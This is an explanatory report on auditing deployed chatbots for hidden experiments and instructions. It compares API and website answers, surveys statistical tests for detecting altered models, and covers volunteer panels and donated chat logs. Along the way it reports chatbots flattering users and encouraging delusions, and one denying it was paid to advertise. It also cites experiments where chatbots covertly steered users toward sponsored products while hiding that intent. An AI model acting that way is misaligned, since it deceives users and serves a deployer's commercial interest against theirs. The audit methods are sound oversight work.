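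Two identical chatbot accounts may get different answers because the model's output is partly random or because the deployer's software has put the accounts in different experiment arms. An auditor can separate these causes by also asking each account the same question several times. Suppose repeated answers from one account recommend different laptops 10% of the time, and answers from two identical accounts differ 18% of the time. The extra 8 points suggest that the accounts have different configurations, which an auditor who skipped the repeats would mistake for noise.

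Timing matters in these comparisons because models change without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how an API version of ChatGPT-5 responded to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It compared its October 2025 results with another project's mid-August results, which used the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behavior such as encouraging a delusion outweighed helpful behavior such as pushing back by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. An auditor who tested one account in August and another in October could have mistaken this change for a difference between the accounts.

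An auditor who varies the question instead of the account must also change only one thing between versions. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into Standard American English. The translators had also made the tweets more formal and often removed swear words. A model that responded worse to the originals might therefore have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

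### Whether the API can stand in for the website

Researchers usually test chatbots through the API, because a program can send it thousands of questions cheaply, while a website may forbid automation. Wang and colleagues tested whether API results match what users see on the websites. Between March and May 2026, they compared two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini, sending the same questions to each website and to the closest matching model in the company's API. The questions came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as science, arithmetic, common sense, social bias and flattery. They asked every question five times by each route and collected about 102,000 answers.

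To synchronize the requests, their software opened a new chat in each session, selected the model and prepared the question. Once every session was ready, it submitted the question in all of them within seconds. The researchers turned off memory, chat history and, where they could, web search. They also had to be careful how they entered the text, because one website turned long pasted questions into file attachments.

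The API scored higher for all seven systems, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6).

| System | Average API lead (points) | Largest API lead on one benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 8.7 (common misconceptions) |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 19.0 (filling in a missing word) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 28.4 (flattery) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.8 (flattery) |
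| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 (flattery) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 19.0 (flattery) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 7.8 (flattery) |

The flattery test gives the model two versions of a personal dispute, one told by the person in the right and one by the person in the wrong. The model fails if it sides with the teller both times. Claude Haiku passed 72.6% of the time through the API but only 44.2% on the website, so an auditor who used only the API would have badly underestimated how often it flattered ordinary users. Scores were sometimes higher on the website. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on the website and 91.5% through the API.

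The website's hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the differences between the website and the API, since the API does not add it. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated prompts to the API requests for five of the systems. The API's answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as the website's, but the accuracy gap remained. Its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points by their measure. A simple average of the gaps in their results table gives 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. In one case, the prompt made the match much worse. On a test of common sense, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the website and 88.3% through the API, but only 63.0% through the API with the prompt.

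The researchers also varied the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning, but these did not explain the gap either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may use different models on their websites and in their APIs. An outsider who obtains what looks like the system prompt still can't count on reproducing what users receive.

A second comparison shows how much of such a gap is noise. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions on bias and safety to ChatGPT's website, without logging in, and to the matching API model. By each route, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off. They counted how often two answers to the same question picked different options.

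| Benchmark | Web search | Two API answers differ | Two website answers differ | API and website answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | off | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| BBQ (bias) | on | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| SafetyBench (safety) | off | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| SafetyBench (safety) | on | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The access route affects the answers, but the effect is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On the BBQ benchmark without search, answers differ between the two routes 13% of the time, while the website's own answers differ between repeated runs 10% of the time. An auditor without the repeated runs would have attributed the whole 13% to the access route, overstating its effect several times over.

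On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate with web search off (88.5% against 85.9%), but the website was more accurate with it on (84.4% against 80.6%). Only about 4% of the web pages that either route cited for a question were cited by both. An API test might therefore miss an instruction that works through the search tool, such as one that ranks a retail partner's pages higher, because the test might never retrieve the pages that website users see.

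The two studies also found opposite gaps between the website and the API when testing GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ without search. Wang and colleagues found that the website scored 2.5 points higher than the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found that it scored 2.8 points lower, though the second gap was only borderline significant. The reason is unclear because one team used business accounts and the other used none, and they drew different questions from the benchmark. An auditor evidently cannot measure the gap once and then correct all later API results for it.

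The gap can be much wider in long conversations. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a troubled user. For the website conversations, research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. ChatGPT-4o on the website referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API version did, and its harmful behavior was only about half as intense. With ChatGPT-5, the website version did worse than the API version, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI's documentation presents both API models as a way to evaluate what ChatGPT users get. The study had only 14 conversations per condition, and its two human graders agreed moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

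*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models on psychological questionnaires and reports less hostility through the API. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) on differences in content moderation between APIs and websites.

### What a check of three accounts can exclude

Accounts on the same website may also have different configurations. Wang and colleagues checked for this by putting 200 BBQ questions to three accounts per company, three times each. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. If the accounts were equally accurate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers did not reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy. For the Claude and Gemini accounts, the p-values were 0.92 or higher.

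However, this test treats the 600 or so answers from each account as independent, when all the accounts answered the same 200 questions and most questions produce the same result every time. Differences in question difficulty therefore cannot explain differences between accounts, and the true noise is smaller than the test assumes.

The study's repeated runs allow a rough estimate of that noise. If two runs disagree about a question with probability d, the variance of a single answer around that question's average is d/2. The standard deviation of an account's score over 600 answers is then √(d/1,200). The next table compares this estimate with the observed spread between accounts.

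| System | Chance that two runs disagree | Expected spread between accounts (points) | Observed spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant) | 5.5% | 0.68 | 1.83 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.4% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.1% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 1.9% | 0.40 | 0.26 |

For Claude and Gemini, the observed spread is about what chance would produce. For ChatGPT, it is nearly three times as large, so a test that compared the accounts question by question would probably have flagged the second one. This estimate is rough because it uses the noise from the main experiment, where conditions may have differed. Claude Sonnet, for example, scored about 84% in the account check but 93.1% on the same benchmark in the main experiment. The result is a good reason to retest the second ChatGPT account, but it doesn't show that the account was in an experiment, much less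 one that favored OpenAI.

Even a clean result from three accounts would have ruled out only slices containing more than about 63% of accounts, and only if the questions would reveal the instruction. BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups such as the old or the poor, so it would be very unlikely to detect an instruction about laptops. The researchers write that their controls do not rule out A/B tests.

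The subscription plans tested limit the result further. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro accounts. They did not test ChatGPT's logged-in Free and Go accounts, which see ads and seem most likely to have a commercial instruction. The other two ChatGPT studies also missed these accounts, because Encarnación and colleagues did not log in and Kirgis and colleagues used the paid Plus plan. Companies may also change business accounts later than consumer accounts, as Anthropic did with auto mode in Claude Code.

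### Comparisons between countries

None of these studies compared countries. Wang and colleagues sent all their requests from one network to keep location constant. Encarnación and colleagues used proxies (relay servers that change a user's apparent address) only to spread out their traffic.

A comparison between countries is harder to design because a deployer's software may determine a user's country from the network address, the place where the user registered or pays, or the language of the app. An auditor who registers an account in Brazil, connects from there and asks questions in Portuguese has changed all of these at once.

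An auditor can use four accounts to separate the effects of registration and location. The auditor registers two in Britain and two in the United States, then connects one of each pair from Britain and the other from the United States. An instruction for British users will affect both British accounts if it depends on registration, both accounts connecting from Britain if it depends on location, and only the British account connecting from Britain if it requires both. The auditor needs at least one duplicate of each account to measure noise, and many more if the instruction reaches only a small share of the country's users.

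Most auditors will use a virtual private network (VPN) to route their traffic through servers in other countries. Websites can often recognize VPN addresses and may treat them differently, for example by showing extra security checks. The auditor should therefore use the same VPN company for every account, including those that connect from the auditor's own country.

The questions can also spoil the comparison if their correct answers depend on the country. The best laptop for a British student may not be the best one for an American, because prices and shops differ. The auditor can avoid this by putting the relevant facts in the question, such as two specific offers with their prices and delivery times, and asking which is better.

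Translation is a bigger problem, since a model may answer differently in French and English because it learned from different texts in each. Suppose a chatbot's website recommends the partner's laptop in 50% of French answers and 35% of English ones, a difference of 15 points. If the same questions through the API give 45% and 34%, then 11 of those points probably come from the model and about 4 from the website's configuration. This calculation, which economists call a difference in differences, assumes that language affects the API's answers in the same way as it would affect the website's without the instruction. The API studies give reason to doubt that assumption. Where possible, the auditor should ask accounts in both countries the same question in the same language.

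### Tests for whether two sets of answers differ

Chatbots usually answer questions about what to buy in several paragraphs, which are harder to compare than multiple-choice answers. A two-sample test compares a set of answers from each of two accounts and calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same configuration.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for comparing two sets of answers, designed to check companies that run other developers' models. The test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is large when answers resemble others from their own set more than they resemble answers from the other set.

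| Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|
| Get the Alder Mini | Get the Birch Mini |
| Get the Alder Air | Get the Birch Air |
| Try the Alder Mini | Try the Birch Mini |

The auditor first scores the similarity of each pair of answers by the share of positions where they have the same word. "Get the Alder Mini" and "Get the Alder Air" match in three positions out of four, so their score is 0.75. The average score is 0.667 for pairs within account 1 and the same for pairs within account 2. For pairs with one answer from each account, it is 0.528. The statistic is the sum of the two averages within accounts, minus twice the average between them:

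0.667 + 0.667 − (2 × 0.528) = 0.278

To judge whether 0.278 is large, the auditor divides the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. Three of the ten divisions, including the original, give 0.278 and none gives more, so the p-value is 0.3. The difference is not statistically significant, even though the accounts recommended different brands every time.

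One cause of this result is that six answers are too few. Even a unique highest score would have given a p-value of 0.1. The other cause is that the statistic gives every word the same weight. One of the other two divisions that reach 0.278 groups both answers that begin with "Try" with "Get the Birch Mini." The combination of "Try" and "Mini" therefore counts as much as the brand in the score.

Collecting more answers solves the first problem. In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 questions and collected an average of ten answers to each, or 250 in total, from each model being compared. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated. They also tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models,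 at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published.

The test can also flag trivial differences, because it compares answers position by position. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that the test flagged one service every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the flagging rate fell to 21%.

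Zhu and colleagues propose a different test, in which the auditor asks the service 100 questions once each and has an authentic copy of the model answer each question 100 times. For each question, the auditor ranks the service's answer among the copy's 100 answers by how likely the copy would be to produce it. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. A hidden system prompt usually makes them bunch together. The questions can be ordinary, and the service needs to receive each one only once, so the company has little chance of recognizing the test.

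*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses questions where two possible answers are almost tied, and needs far fewer requests per check. Its basic version raises an alarm if an answer appears in the original sample or the new one but not both. If two answers are equally likely and the new sample contains three responses, all three will match by chance 25% of the time, causing a false alarm. In practice, the method therefore combines five questions and measures how far the answers have shifted. The researchers used it to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a notice from the company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a model to an entirely different one.

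A very sensitive test may also flag small differences in how honest companies run the same model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The next table compares the four methods.

| Method | Requests per check | Also needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | about 250 | a reference set of about 250 answers | 77.4% median detection rate with 5% false alarms |
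| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | a copy of the model | 86% to 90% average detection rate for hidden jailbreak prompts with 5% false alarms |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | 15 | 250 earlier answers and control over randomness | a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time |
| Mei and colleagues | a few hundred | a model to score the answers locally | detects substitution in 10% of requests; all 26 ordinary honest services met the false alarm standard |

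The detection rates are not directly comparable because the methods were tested on different changes. The hidden prompts in the study by Zhu and colleagues were "jailbreaks", which tell a model to ignore its safety rules and so change its answers drastically. Their detection rate is also an average over cases in which the company uses the altered model for anywhere from none to all of the requests. A hidden line about one electronics chain would be much harder to detect, and would not affect the answers to most questions.

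Outsiders do not have a copy of the model behind closed chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the consumer apps do not let them control the randomness. The approach of Gao and colleagues still works if an auditor uses one account's answers as the reference for another's. But collecting 250 answers from each of 300 accounts would mean 75,000 answers, so an auditor might test only accounts that already look suspicious.

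A test that finds no significant difference between two accounts does not show that they have the same configuration, because it may have had too few answers to detect a difference. To support a claim that they match, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference exceeds a chosen limit unless the data show otherwise. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for statistics like the MMD. Equivalence tests require a lot of data. If two accounts each recommend a partner's laptop about half the time, the auditor needs about 1,700 answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within five percentage points of each other.

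### Whose interests a difference serves

A test of the full text would also flag a harmless experiment, such as one that shortens answers, so an auditor concerned about favoritism should measure the recommendation itself.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the choices that AI agents make, such as which tool to use, and ignores their wording. Two answers count as identical if they pick the same option in response to the same type of question, and as completely different otherwise. The statistic then reduces to a comparison of percentages. Suppose a chatbot recommends the partner's laptop in 50% of its answers to one account, a rival's in 30% and neither in 20%, while the figures for another account are 30%, 50% and 20%. The distance is the sum of the squared differences, 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08.

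This would solve the problem of the Alder and Birch laptops, since "get" and "try" would no longer count. But the distance would be the same if the two accounts swapped places, so the auditor can't tell from it which one favors the partner and has to look at the percentages. Even these are ambiguous, since the first account might recommend the partner more often because it has a better search tool and the partner's laptop is better value.

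Paired questions can help settle this. The auditor writes two questions that are identical except that the deployer's partner and a rival swap places, and makes clear which choice is better for the user. For example, both shops sell the same laptop with the same delivery and returns, but one charges £50 more. The partner is more expensive in half the questions, and the rival is in the other half. The auditor also alternates which shop comes first, because a model may be more likely to recommend the first option. The table gives invented results for a flagged account and an ordinary one.

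| | Flagged account | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the partner when the rival is £50 cheaper | 24 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Recommends the rival when the partner is £50 cheaper | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

A model that is simply error-prone should make both mistakes about equally often, as the chatbot does on the ordinary account. On the flagged account, it makes the mistake that benefits the partner 12% of the time and the opposite mistake 2% of the time, an imbalance of 10 percentage points, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary account. The difference of 9.5 points is more than three times its standard error of 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences in style or general quality are also unlikely explanations, because they would not consistently produce errors that cost users money and benefit the partner.

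This test could miss a subtler instruction. The laptop instruction applies only where the partner's products are a reasonable choice, and the model might not consider the more expensive of two identical offers reasonable. The auditor should also ask about cases where neither option is clearly better for the user, such as two different laptops at the same price, and count how often each shop's laptop comes first. A well-known shop may come first because of its reputation, but reputation should influence both accounts equally, so the comparison with the ordinary account largely removes its effect.

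The same method works for political instructions. To test for an instruction about the data center tax, the auditor could ask for the arguments about that tax and about a similar warehouse tax that the deployer has no reason to oppose. If the chatbot's answers to accounts in the state open with the cost to households only for the data center tax, and its answers to accounts in the next state treat both taxes alike, an instruction is a plausible explanation. A local search tool that returns more articles by the tax's opponents could also cause the difference.

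Harvey and colleagues used a similar method, for a different purpose, on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They asked it equivalent questions in different dialects of English and compared the quality of the answers. Questions in dialects with lower social status got worse answers, and typing errors widened the gap. The researchers could measure who was worse off because they judged each answer by how well it served the user.

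If every account on the website has the instruction, the ordinary account will favor the partner as much as the flagged one, and comparing them will show no difference. The auditor then needs a comparison from outside the website. The API is one option, provided that it does not have the instruction too. Another is to build a replica. Kirgis and colleagues note that Harvey's team also compared Rufus with a replica they had built on an OpenAI model. A replica will differ from the original in many ways, so its overall scores are a poor guide, but it has no instruction from the retailer. If the original makes far more mistakes in the retailer's favor than against it, and the replica makes both kinds equally often, the auditor has some evidence of favoritism without having found an account that lacks the instruction.

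## Evidence gathered from real users' accounts

The comparisons described so far all use accounts that the auditor opened, so they would miss an instruction restricted to long-standing users. An auditor can avoid this by recruiting people who have had their accounts for years. These volunteers can ask the chatbot set questions or donate records of past chats. An auditor can also follow up on odd answers that some users report without being asked.

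### What a real account carries

A long-standing account gives the deployer's software much more information to base its selections on than a new one does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. Its memory held 2,050 entries about 65 of them, and ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without an explicit request. About half of the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the users.

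What a chatbot shows a user can also depend on payment and inferred traits. ChatGPT already uses a person's plan and estimated age to decide whether to show ads. According to OpenAI, it may also use past chats and memories to choose the ads if personalization is on. A deployer could use the same signals to decide which users' chats include a particular instruction.

Auditors can build a history artificially, but it takes a long time. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this for two invented people on five AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Building the histories and testing what the services remembered took about 3,800 conversations and 400 hours. The memories that users could see contained about 20% less information than the services had stored, and all five services still revealed some of the stored information after the researchers deleted everything.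 An auditor therefore can't make two accounts identical by copying the visible memories, or fully reset an account by deleting them.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents operate the test accounts, because accounts run by researchers tend to behave predictably. But an agent would still have to wait two years for a new account to be two years old. The 300 ChatGPT users whom Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* had, on average, been active for 714 days and held 461 conversations. Some of them would almost certainly have qualified for an instruction restricted to accounts with at least two years of use and 500 conversations.

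### A field study of 800 users

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested whether real accounts get different answers than the API gives. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They recruited evenly among Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

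The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the questions were requests for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. Two tested knowledge of college medicine and two moral judgment. The researchers also put the same questions repeatedly to the API versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had told participants to use.

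Real accounts received more varied recommendations than the API gave on all nine questions. When the question asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers real users received. On one medical question, different users got all four possible answers, although the researchers had deliberately picked questions on which the API's answers also varied.

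An auditor who took the API's 93% as normal might have accused the website of suppressing Tesla. But the study can't show what caused the difference. Memory, location, the website's system prompt and experiments could all have contributed. Each participant also asked each question only once, so the results don't show how much a single account's answers vary. And the survey changed some of the accounts it measured, because ChatGPT users were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions before they asked the questions.

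The researchers tried to imitate real users by adding invented profiles or other people's chats to the API requests. The answers tended to vary more with the profiles than they did across real accounts, and less with the chats. Neither method is a reliable guide to how much the answers given to ordinary users should differ.

Participants also dropped out and made mistakes. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished it. Some of the others did not want to log in, and some lost patience with a slow chatbot. To check the answers, the researchers asked participants for share links, which open a copy of a chat, and examined 50 of them. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, four showed earlier messages in the same chat and one had the wrong content. These errors hardly affect a comparison of averages, but in a search for a 1% slice of accounts,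 volunteers' mistakes could easily outnumber the accounts in it.

### How shoppers exposed Instacart's price tests

Volunteers have exposed hidden experiments at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a study the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 shoppers took part in five tests at Target and Safeway stores in four cities.

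In four of the tests, the shoppers joined a video call. Researchers told them which store to select and helped them add the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. The shoppers then took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Because they all shopped at once, a price change during the day could not explain any differences between the prices they saw. For the fifth test, volunteers met in a conference room in Washington, so their locations could not explain the differences either. The results were similar. Many submissions had missing items, the wrong package size or the wrong store, and the researchers could use only 193 of them.

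About 74% of the items had more than one price. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. The highest price was 23% above the lowest, the widest gap for any item in the study. Among items with more than one price, the average gap was 13%, and basket totals differed by about 7%.

The shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices on every item, as would happen if each group were an arm of an experiment. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, and 5% were in the group with the highest prices. Age, race, gender and income did not explain who saw higher prices. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random and did not use personal data.

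Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price and that only ten retailers ran such tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it collected Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing the size of that charge. On December 22, 2025, 13 days after the study came out, Instacart ended the price tests, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. It still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions.

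The four online tests averaged 45 usable shoppers each. By the coverage formula, 45 random accounts have at least a 95% chance of including any given arm with more than 6.4% of users, but only a 36% chance of including a 1% arm. The study succeeded partly because Instacart's price groups were large.

### From prices to answers

An auditor of chatbots can copy the simultaneous design by having volunteers on a video call all paste the same question within a minute. The answers are harder to interpret than prices, because a chatbot's answer can vary at random each time the question is asked, whereas a price does not, so one screenshot is enough to record it. Even on multiple-choice questions, where answers can vary in far fewer ways than shopping advice, Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that repeated answers agreed 94.8% of the time on chatbot websites and 96.9% through the API.

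Each volunteer therefore has to ask several questions, because a single answer provides almost no evidence. Suppose the partner's laptop comes first in 30% of ordinary answers and in 60% of answers from accounts with the instruction. If each volunteer asks 20 questions, and the auditor flags accounts where the partner comes first at least 11 times, the auditor will catch 76% of the accounts with the instruction and wrongly flag 1.7% of the others. With 300 volunteers and the instruction in 1% of accounts, the auditor can expect about two real cases and five false alarms, few enough to retest.

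That calculation assumes that all ordinary accounts favor the partner equally often, but the study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo casts doubt on this. A chatbot that remembers one user as a gamer and another as a retired teacher should give them different advice about laptops. The auditor can reduce this problem by stating the budget and intended use in every question. Volunteers can also ask half of the questions with memory off. If the partner still comes first unusually often in those answers, memory is probably not the cause. Memory should stay on for the other half, because the instruction to favor the partner might apply only then.

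The audit can change the accounts as well. If a volunteer asks 20 questions about laptops, the chatbot may save a memory that they are shopping for one, so the auditor should mix in other subjects and vary the order. A deployer could easily spot the audit if 300 volunteers pasted the same text at the same moment. Giving each volunteer a different wording makes the audit harder to spot, but it also makes the answers harder to compare.

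### Donated chat logs

Chats from before an audit began do not have this problem, because neither the user nor the deployer knew that an auditor would read them. Participants in a study by Karnam and colleagues obtained their records from OpenAI using their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They then donated the records for $5, with small extra payments for a survey and other files. The donations contained 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. The records gave the time of each message and the model used, but the researchers' list of fields does not include the system prompt or the experiment arm.

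ChatGPT's export feature also works outside Europe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used an AI model to rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers about health. The model classed about a fifth of the health conversations as high-risk when it was given each conversation alone. That share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the model was also given relevant facts the user had revealed in earlier chats.

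An auditor looking for favoritism wants the whole history for a similar reason. A recommendation for a £900 laptop may look reasonable if the auditor can't see that the user mentioned a £400 limit the month before.

Logs are limited because the auditor does not choose the questions. The donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues held an average of about nine conversations every two weeks. A 14-day experiment on 1% of users would include about three of the 300 donors, who would have about 27 conversations between them in that time. If users ask what to buy in 2% of conversations, the auditor should expect about half a relevant conversation. Logs are more useful for auditing instructions that last for months or affect common subjects. They can also help an auditor investigate an experiment after it has ended, when it is too late to ask new questions.

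### Whether users notice on their own

Spontaneous reports are free for an auditor and can come from users of any configuration, but users only report problems they notice. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested this on 179 people, who thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, with no ads, undisclosed ads in the answers, or ads with a "Sponsored" label. Participants used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters, and sent a median of 20 messages.

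In the versions of the experimental chatbot with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Another asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. About half of the participants shown an ad label did not notice it. Most users of a real chatbot would be less likely to notice ads, because the experimental one inserted a product whenever it was even remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average.

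Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger experiment with newer models. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page promoted sponsored books only by listing them near the top, and 22% of people chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61% did, and only 22% of that group reported any bias. When they also told it to hide its intentions, 41% chose a sponsored book and 15% reported bias.

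The study's figures imply that about 12% of search page users also reported bias, nearly as many as with the secretive chatbot. An auditor would therefore learn very little from the number of complaints, but more from their content. When users of the search page named products they thought it had favored, 24% of those products were sponsored, close to the 20% expected by chance. For the secretive chatbot, the figure was 68%. An auditor should ask each user which company or product the chatbot seemed to favor, and check whether the reports agree.

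When an instruction reaches only a small share of users, their reports are easily lost among mistaken reports from everyone else. Suppose an instruction reaches 10,000 of a chatbot's million users and 15% of them notice it. If only 2% of the other users wrongly suspect a similar one, 93% of the suspicions will come from users who never received the instruction.

Individual reports are also hard to verify. In November 2026, Search Engine Roundtable, a news site, described several unfamiliar layouts of ChatGPT's search results that users had posted on X. One showed only web results, and another put a "See more" button under the AI's answer. The reporter couldn't reproduce any of them. The layouts may still have been real, since a reporter with one account would have only a 1% chance of seeing a layout shown to 1% of accounts. But without a second sighting, an experiment is hard to distinguish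 from a bug or a fake screenshot. A slanted answer is even harder to document than a new layout, because it looks like any other answer.

User reports are easier to check when they come with better records of the chats. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets users submit a chat's share link, their purpose and how well the chat went. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports, 194 of them with a usable transcript. The students rated their satisfaction with the chats at 4.19 out of 5 on average but said that 23% of the chats had failed to achieve their goal, so satisfaction ratings alone would have hidden many of the problems.

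Users' complaints helped expose faults at Anthropic, and an auditor can treat such complaints as leads. The auditor should ask the user who complained to repeat the question several times, then have volunteers on the same plan and in the same country ask the chatbot the same question.

### Who volunteers and what they risk

Volunteers are not typical users. Of the 300 donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues, 61% were men, 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus and only four were 65 or older. The Instacart study recruited partly from Consumer Reports members and required people who could shop, take screenshots and follow a video call at the same time.

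An auditor can correct for underrepresented groups by setting a quota for each group and recruiting until it is full, or by weighting the results so that people from those groups count for more. If a tenth of all users were 65 or older but only four of 300 donors were, each of those four would need a weight of 7.5. The effective sample size would then fall from 300 to about 191, because so much would depend on four people. Weighting can improve an estimate of how many users have an instruction, but it does not make the sample more likely to include that instruction. Whatever their weight, the four accounts have only a 34% chance of including an instruction that reaches a tenth of older users. To raise that chance, the auditor has to recruit more older people.

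Quotas and weights also can't correct for traits that nobody measures. People who would never let a stranger read their chats will be missing from every set of donated logs, and a deployer could write an instruction that targets the subjects those people discuss.

Privacy is a larger concern with logs than with set questions, since a full history can reveal illnesses, debts and other people's secrets. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a script remove personal details on each participant's own computer before the upload. In the resulting data, generic labels replace names and locations, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). An auditor of shopping advice would have to adapt such a script to keep the names of shops and products, which are the evidence. Answers to set questions also need redacting on the volunteer's computer, since they may include personal details from the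 chatbot's memory.

Anonymity can conflict with a volunteer's right to withdraw. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) said that participants could not have their chats deleted after donating them, because the researchers kept no link between people and data. MonitrLLM stores a random identifier in the user's browser, which lets participants view and delete their reports. An auditor who wants to retest flagged accounts must keep some link to the volunteers, and should store their contact details separately from their answers.

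Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn that the chatbot's terms of service may also restrict automated questioning. They limited their own software to 150 questions every three hours. Volunteers can paste questions by hand, but this is slow and error-prone. If the deployer objected and closed a volunteer's account, that person could lose years of chats, so the consent form should mention this risk.

### How large a panel would have to be

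Suppose an auditor wants a 95% chance of finding an instruction that reaches 10% of the users in any group, and that the first test and the retest together catch 70% of affected accounts. Each group then needs 42 volunteers. Dividing users by country (ten countries), plan (free or paid) and account age (more or less than two years) makes 40 groups, or 1,680 volunteers. The table shows what such a panel could find in one round of testing, if the volunteers in each group resemble a random sample of its users.

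| Hidden slice | Chance that the panel finds it |
|---|---|
| 10% of one group | 95% |
| 1% of one group | 26% |
| 1% of every group | over 99% |
| 0.1% of every group | 69% |

An auditor with less money could use a covering design with 20 of the 40 groups (840 volunteers), but might miss an instruction that applies only to long-standing free accounts in Brazil.

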